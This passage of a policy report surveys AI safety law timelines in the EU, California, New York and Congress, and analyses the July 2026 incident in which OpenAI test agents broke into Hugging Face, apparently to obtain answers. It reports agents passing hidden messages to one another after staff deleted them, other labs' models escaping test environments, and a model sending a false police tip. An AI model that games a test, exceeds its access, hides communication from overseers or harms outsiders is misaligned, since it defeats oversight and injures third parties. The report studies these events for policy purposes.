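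A fine changes the companies' choice only if it is large enough. A company that cares only about money will comply when *qF* > *g*, where *q* is the probability that the regulator catches a violation, *F* is the fine, and *g* is what the company gains by breaking the rule. If releasing two months early is worth $100 million, a $1 million fine will not deter such a company, even if the regulator catches every violation. Giving the regulator power to block the release works better because it takes away the gain.

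### Treebeard and the hobbits

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared the politics of AI to an episode in *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a wise but slow tree-like creature, to defend his forest from an army that is cutting it down. Treebeard takes a whole day to greet another tree. Amodei wrote that four years earlier AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, but that they now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei thought one or two more years of the same trend would probably bring his "country of geniuses in a datacenter", between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

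Amodei accepts that there are often good reasons for this slowness. In 2023 and 2024, he argues, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

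If legislators wait until a risk is clear and then take several years to pass a law, the law will arrive years after the risk does. They can avoid this delay by legislating much faster than usual, or by passing a general law early and leaving the details for later. The European Union chose to legislate early.

### The EU timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act mostly regulates AI by its use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses loan applicants. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

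The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT, but legislators added some during the negotiations. All providers of such models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their providers must test for severe risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. These are the most important parts of the Act for a plan concerned with advanced AI.

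In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. The table shows each period in completed months, from the 2021 proposal to the current date.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | Unchanged | 3 years 3 months |
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | 3 years 9 months |
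| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | 5 years 3 months |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

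The bans and the duties for general-purpose models applied on the dates in the 2024 text. The general-purpose duties began two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release. They were weaker at first, because the Commission could not fine anyone for another year and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The code of practice explaining how to comply was due by 2 May 2025 but did not appear until 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. Most leading American developers signed it, but Meta refused.

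### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties depended on standards and guidance that the legislature left others to write. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and technical standards are supposed to turn them into specific tests and documents. If a company follows an official standard, regulators presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the work continued into 2026. The Commission then missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

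In July 2025, after dozens of European chief executives had asked for a two-year delay, a Commission spokesman told reporters that there would be no pause. On 19 November, the Commission proposed a delay. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. It delayed those duties by sixteen months for high-risk uses and by twelve months for regulated products.

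There is a reasonable case for the delay. Without standards, each company would have had to guess what the law meant, which is harder for a small company than for a large one with its own lawyers. Inspectors would have had no agreed tests to apply, so companies might have produced a lot of paperwork without making their systems safer. The postponed duties also mainly concern AI used in areas such as employment and credit. The rules for the most capable general-purpose models kept their dates, so the delay did little harm to plans for controlling them.

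One argument against the postponement is that the people the high-risk rules were meant to protect, such as job applicants rejected by a faulty system, will have to wait sixteen months longer for those protections. Companies that prepared for August 2026 also spent money that their slower competitors saved, which gives all companies a reason to prepare less for the next deadline. The same standards bodies still have to finish the work, and a second postponement would be easier to justify now that there has been a first.

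The delay seems defensible, but the original timetable was a mistake. Legislators fixed a date that depended on standards nobody had written, and set no penalty if the standards bodies were late. The Omnibus also shows that the EU can legislate quickly. It took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the Act. The amendment also added a ban on AI apps that make fake nude images, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, about four months after it became law. Legislators this time had a narrow subject and a date they could not ignore, whereas in 2021 they had to agree on how to regulate a whole technology.

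### California and New York

US states have acted before Congress. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue them if a model caused severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He also feared that it would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

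Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents to the state, and not retaliate against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. But the law dropped SB 1047's audits and its shutdown requirement. The duty to publish a framework applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, more than fifteen times as much.

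Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version of New York's RAISE Act after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The legislature's version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law, which Hochul signed that December, largely follows California's and has maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

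SB 53 is strong evidence that law isn't always slow. Its sponsor introduced it in January 2025, and it took effect less than twelve months later. But if a plan needed SB 1047, then SB 53 was a weaker substitute that came late. Amodei thinks transparency was the right aim at the time, so he would presumably call SB 53 a success. He also says Anthropic helped pass both state laws and a third, SB 315 in Illinois.

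In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. President Trump then pursued the same aim by executive order. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes his earlier orders as attempts to win the AI race partly by "preempting or penalizing" burdensome state laws. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Relying on a federal law for AI safety is therefore also risky, because the law that passes could remove stronger state protections.

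### Congress in 2026

The first serious federal proposal of 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, required large developers to publish safety frameworks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft in June, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

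By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gives several reasons. Trump had called the concerns about AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Members had also introduced competing bills, including one that would have the Energy Department test advanced models and another that would require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

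The most important talks were in the Senate, where majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz were working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised Reuters' reporting on their draft. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

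Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said any session would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. Later that day, six companies signed the White House accord, which Duball said kept the country on a self-regulatory path.

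Senator John Kennedy was more pessimistic. He said in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that passing a broad AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too. He was seeking the Senate's unanimous consent for a narrow bill requiring companies to have a kill switch, which they would control themselves.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, four weeks after 6 December. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump can veto its bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

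AI companies are also trying to shape the law. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. If he is right, Anthropic was proposing a weaker law in October than Amodei had asked for in June.

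### FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR

Three stronger bills were under discussion by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws. Trahan had dropped such a provision from FRONTIER when she revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

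| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need a licence before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards that also cover a company's internal use of its models |

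SAFE AI goes furthest. A company would have to meet the government's safety standards before it released a model or used it internally. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of its research. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Amodei's proposed waiting period would only delay the use of new models in such research.

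SAFE AI is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Its Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, supports outside checks but wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). In that November announcement, Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

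Most of SAFE AI's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, probably because CAISI would first need to write standards, recruit evaluators who understand frontier models, and arrange secure access to the companies' systems. The EU's experience suggests that a shorter period could end in another postponement.

But Hashim calls the 18-month wait the bill's biggest problem. If the new Congress passed SAFE AI on its first day and Trump signed it that day, the main duties would begin in July 2028, just after the end of the period in which Amodei expects his country of geniuses. In 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its most capable public model every 69 to 84 days. At that pace, it would release six or seven more during the 18 months.

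The bill does provide for the interval by letting the commerce secretary order an emergency halt to a dangerous model almost as soon as the bill becomes law. But the secretary would have to know about the danger to use that power in time, and the evaluators most likely to find it would not yet be in place. The sponsors could narrow this gap by starting incident reporting and access for evaluators early, since neither needs a finished safety standard.

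### Clearance before release

On 2 June 2026, without waiting for Congress, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, less than two weeks after postponing a similar one because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead (PBS, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

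Such testing already existed on a smaller scale. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted models to CAISI, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

Within weeks, the government was applying much more pressure than "voluntary" implies. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. It used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic later said the government had acted after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards (MLex, *Anthropic says US government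 lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-5.6. Altman told staff in June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). About 20 partners could use the model at first. CAISI ran further tests, OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions, and by 8 July the Commerce Department had cleared a wide release (Stan, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, 2026).

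A White House official said that the White House does not approve releases and that companies alone decide the timing. But two people familiar with the matter told CNBC, in a report republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration was now dictating who could use the newest models. The June order against Anthropic makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. A company may cooperate with a voluntary review knowing that the government can use export controls if the company refuses.

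The administration also came close to meeting its own deadlines. The June order called for a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities, and it opened about two weeks late. The testing framework was due by 1 August (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). Companies could examine it by 3 August (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026), and the White House finalised it later that month but had still not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

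The executive branch established a form of pre-release control in about five weeks, while Congress failed to bring a bill to a vote. This is a serious objection to inferring from Congress's record that the government cannot act in time. The administration has also shown that it will hold back a leading company's product, which is the hardest part of the FAA-style system that Amodei proposed.

The arrangement has several weaknesses as a substitute for a law, though. The June order covers cyber capabilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but likely to deceive its users might never qualify for the review. The framework covers access before a model goes to outside partners, but some of the most serious risks arise when a developer uses a new model in its own research. Outsiders cannot see whether officials apply the framework equally to every company because it is unpublished. A control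 meant to improve safety can also reduce independent testing, as when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from British testers until it had made US systems secure (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

An executive order is easy to reverse, too. President Biden's order of October 2023 made some developers report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. The present arrangement could end just as suddenly if the president concludes that it is helping China. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, argued in July that it was, writing "This is how you lose the AI race" when the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that nearly matched the best American ones.

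### How fast a law can be

The table shows how late legislators could start and still have a duty apply by June 2028, the end of Amodei's range. Each row assumes they move at the pace of an earlier measure.

| Measure | Time from start to duty | Latest start for June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from introduction | 1 year | June 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from introduction | 1 year 10 months | August 2026 |
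| EU duties for general-purpose models, from ChatGPT's release | 2 years 8 months | October 2025 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models, from the Commission's proposal | 4 years 3 months | March 2024 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, from the Commission's proposal | 6 years 7 months | November 2021 |

A law would arrive in time only if it moved as fast as SB 53. SB 53 passed quickly partly because it required little that the companies were not already doing, and because a state legislature dominated by one party does not need the cross-party agreement that a divided federal government needs. A federal law with binding technical standards would probably take longer.

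Workplace safety standards give an idea of how long the AI standards could take. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined 58 standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued between 1981 and 2010. Its report *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that they took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. The 18 months in SAFE AI would be near the fast end of that range. The comparison is imperfect, since courts and procedural rules require unusually detailed evidence from that agency, and Congress could give CAISI a simpler procedure. The figures also leave out standards the agency never finished, which makes its record look better than it was.

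The history of the industries Amodei takes as models suggests that Congress can act faster. Congress passed the first major federal car safety law in September 1966, less than a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* made the subject a national scandal. The first standards applied to cars built from January 1968, sixteen months after the law. Congress created the FAA in August 1958, about two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. A drug safety bill had made little progress for four years when a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. The bill became law the following June.

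Legislators can therefore move quickly once they agree that a danger is real. But in all three industries they agreed only after people had died, and the technology changed slowly enough that the law still fitted when it passed. An AI law that followed the same pattern would be useful after a serious accident that society could recover from, but it would come too late for a plan that has to prevent the first accident.

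Law sometimes comes in time. The EU's bans and general-purpose duties took effect on schedule, and California's law came into force within a year. These measures mostly relied on documents the companies could write themselves or on bans that needed no technical standard. The requirements that were delayed or dropped, including the EU's high-risk duties, SB 1047's audits and New York's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, were harder to carry out or more expensive for the companies. A safety plan can reasonably count on a law to require transparency by a certain date, but has much less reason to count on one that grants the power to stop a model.

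### The five questions

1. **What did the plan need?** Binding duties on every frontier developer to test and secure its models, and a legal power to stop the dangerous ones.
2. **Who had to act?** The EU's legislators and standards bodies, state legislatures and governors, and the US Congress and president.
3. **By when?** The AI Act set its own dates, from February 2025 to August 2027. Congress has no deadline, but on Amodei's estimate the duties would have to apply by some point between mid-2027 and mid-2028.
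4. **What arrived?** The EU's bans and its duties for general-purpose models came on time, and its high-risk duties are now twelve to sixteen months behind the original schedule. California delivered a weaker law than SB 1047 in January 2026, and New York's weakened law is due on 1 January 2027. Congress had passed no frontier safety law by 6 December 2026.
5. **What took its place?** In the United States, the administration reviewed new models before release under an unpublished framework, with export controls as a threat, and relied on the companies' voluntary accord.

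## The response to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Congress regulated drugs, aircraft and cars soon after people had died. Many AI safety plans rely on a similar reaction to a less harmful event. They expect a warning shot, meaning an incident serious enough to alarm companies and governments but mild enough for society to recover from, and they assume that a fast, coordinated response will follow. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answers. The harm was limited and the news spread within days, so the incident was close to what these plans describe.

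### Soares's argument from COVID-19

Four years earlier, *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) had argued that governments had already failed an easier test. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In early 2021 he advised people worried about AI to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. Because COVID-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, he thought it should have been possible to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. This research often depends on public money and, by his account, had only a handful of enthusiasts. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and its dangers are harder to demonstrate.

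By 2022 no global ban was close, and Soares judged that the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". He concluded that anyone who expects governments to behave sensibly after an AI incident needs to explain why good advice will influence them so much more by then.

Readers raised several objections. One listed cases in which governments had acted, including the response to the September 11 attacks, Year 2000 computer repairs and asteroid tracking. This reader thought a government's response depends partly on whether its leaders feel personally at risk, whether the harm is sudden and whether a workable option is ready. Another pointed out that COVID-19 is a single case, and that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. A defender of Soares replied that handling AI is harder than any of the listed tasks, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

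The reply most relevant to 2026 suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading AI companies to slow down even if no law changed, which could give safety researchers a couple more years.

Part of what Soares wanted happened in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In this report's terms, that was late and weakened delivery, because it came five years after the pandemic began and covered only one country's public funding. A five-year delay would matter much more in AI, where developers release new models every few months.

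### Nine days to find the source

Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in without knowing who was responsible. It told law enforcement and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI began investigating its agents after their later activity in its own systems, rather than the break-in, set off an internal alert. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings and realised they were investigating the same event.

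OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible for the break-in. It had learned this one day earlier, about nine days after the break-in began.

OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance to prevent the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) records that on 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal OpenAI service. Staff revoked the stolen credentials, repaired the flaw and deleted messages that the agents had been leaving for one another. But four days later the agents found another way to communicate, and the break-in began about a week after the outage.

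The table lists the main steps that followed the break-in. A step is binding if a company cannot refuse it without breaking the law, and coordinated if two or more organisations agreed to act together.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Voluntary or binding | Separate or coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 13 July | Hugging Face stops the break-in | Voluntary | Separate |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | Voluntary | Separate |
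| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations | Voluntary | Coordinated between the two |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | Voluntary | Coordinated with Hugging Face |
| By 10 August | Anthropic and Meta report similar incidents | Voluntary | Separate |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Voluntary | Separate |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research publish an outside investigation | Voluntary | Coordinated with OpenAI, on its terms |
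| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary | Coordinated |
| 30 September | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena | Binding | Separate |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Binding if a court rules for the state | Separate |

No step taken in response to the break-in was both binding and coordinated, although many AI safety plans need a response that is both. The two legal steps came from the same state, 81 and 128 days after the break-in began.

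### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's main response. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI had also shut down the family of models most responsible for the break-in.

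The break-in was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI had also determined on 7 August that Astra, an upcoming model that played no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that level, and that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Altman, however, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

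OpenAI kept an if-then commitment at some disadvantage to itself, six months after Anthropic had dropped its own. But OpenAI alone decided what to pause and for how long. On the day it announced the pause, it said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI said it needed a broader approach, and the new version could be stricter. But it could also remove the duty to pause, and nobody outside the company could prevent that.

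### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details within three days of its disclosure. The company promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published the report on 26 August, 36 days after the disclosure.

OpenAI also let two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices. It first allowed them two days, then invited them back twice. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

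The three investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined as the relevant period, according to a summary by one of them (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI could redact the report, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible for the break-in. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that they had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled the problem.

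These limits excluded the questions most useful for preventing another incident. Some readers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, objected to calling the report independent, because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Others were glad to have more than the company's own account. Both views are reasonable. The public learned much more from the report about the agents' behaviour than a law would have required, but very little about the management of the company that ran them.

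METR has since called on companies to log such incidents routinely and to have outsiders investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

### Other companies and governments

Anthropic and Meta both reported that their models had escaped test environments. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cyber testing, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI's disclosure probably made it easier for others to disclose incidents. But KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that a developer that has reported no such incidents may still have had some, since nothing obliges it to tell the public.

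In the federal government's first response, a White House official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026)). Members of Congress introduced bills within days, and some also asked for hearings and a full investigation in a letter published by Rep. Casar's office. OpenAI answered their questions on 31 August, but a follow-up letter called the answer "insufficient" because the company had not released the agents' logs. Fifteen states also jointly demanded an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), but neither their demand nor those from Congress had the force of a court order.

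California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, SB 53, but a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They think a regulator could dispute each condition, and that the last would be the hardest to meet.

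Under the law, people must therefore establish how dangerous an incident was before anyone has to report it, although they would often need a report to find out. This gap did little harm here, because Hugging Face had already gone public and OpenAI came forward a day after finding the connection, when SB 53 would have allowed fifteen days. The gap matters more when no victim notices the incident. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported.

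### California's lawsuit

California eventually turned to much older, more general law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, and he wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

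California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 of them (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). No court has tested the claim yet, and the two totals may be based on different definitions of an incident.

Penalties alone are unlikely to change OpenAI's behaviour. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation. Experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. A court could reach a much larger figure by counting each misled customer as a violation, but an order to change how the company tests its models would matter more. As of 6 December, the suit is 20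 days old, and such cases often take years.

### How well Soares's prediction held up

The government response so far supports Soares. Almost five months after the break-in, the clearest legal obligation it has produced is one state's subpoena. Congress has passed no frontier safety law, and the federal government has settled for a voluntary accord.

He looks too pessimistic about the companies. A reader of his essay had set up a prediction market on whether some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028, and it stood at 7%. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for help to slow development. OpenAI paused some training, and Anthropic later delayed a model. Other alarming disclosures that year contributed to these responses along with the break-in. The pauses lasted only weeks, while the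 reader who foresaw them had hoped for years.

The incident is a limited test of his argument because it did little damage. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and nobody was injured. Governments might do far more after an attack that shut down hospitals. But a plan that relies on a severe incident to trigger a response also relies on that incident stopping short of catastrophe, which nobody can ensure. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds that people respond to an event only if they have already worked out what it would mean. It argues that earlier warning shots failed because even experts disagreed about what they were seeing.

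### The false tip in Philadelphia

A smaller incident also shows how long detection and disclosure can take. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in a report on unintended actions by its models. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*'s *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

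The tip was marked as spam and seems to have done no harm. But Anthropic took about two months to deal with it, while OpenAI took nine or ten days in July. The most likely explanation is that Hugging Face noticed the intruders and raised the alarm, whereas nobody in Philadelphia had a reason to suspect an AI. Two cases are too few for a base rate. Still, in both, the developer was slow to learn what its own models had done, and a plan for a fast response cannot start until someone knows about the incident.

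### Mengesha's coordination gap

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and contain little about how different organisations would coordinate if prevention failed. Even very reliable prevention fails eventually. If each of 100 independent tests has a 99% chance of staying contained, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

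He attributes the gap to incentives. Everyone benefits from a good emergency response, but the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the burden, so each has a reason to leave it to others. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments on climate policy, players must jointly contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who would prefer to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back.

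Mengesha looks for remedies in fields that have prepared for rare disasters. In nuclear safety, the International Atomic Energy Agency maintains a common scale for classifying incidents, so that people in different countries do not have to argue over terms during an emergency. In pandemic preparedness, the International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, even while the facts are uncertain. He also cites the American system for protecting infrastructure such as power and water, which names in advance the agency to bring each sector's operators together.

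His own proposal is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state in a filed plan what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two organisations each relying on the other to shut something down. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when the conditions they had set were met.

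The July incident supports his diagnosis. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI had records of its agents' activity, but the two companies did not combine this evidence until 20 July. A standing channel for sharing such evidence could have let them do so several days earlier. A reporting deadline would have helped less, since OpenAI disclosed the incident almost as soon as it understood what had happened.

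Hugging Face met another obstacle that planning could have removed. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the requests were blocked by safeguards that could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, instead. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted cyber defenders only afterwards. An arrangement to verify victims quickly would require very little of developers and would not need agreement on how dangerous AI is.

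The borrowed remedies may fit AI imperfectly. Mengesha acknowledges that nuclear and health officials built trust over decades, and that AI incidents are harder to classify than a reactor fault or an outbreak. The dispute over whether July's events counted under SB 53 is an example. He also thinks openness about plans might help a good deal even without legal force. That is plausible for sharing clues but less plausible for stopping a profitable model, because a company then has a strong reason to depart from its plan.

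### Clarke's fantasy documents

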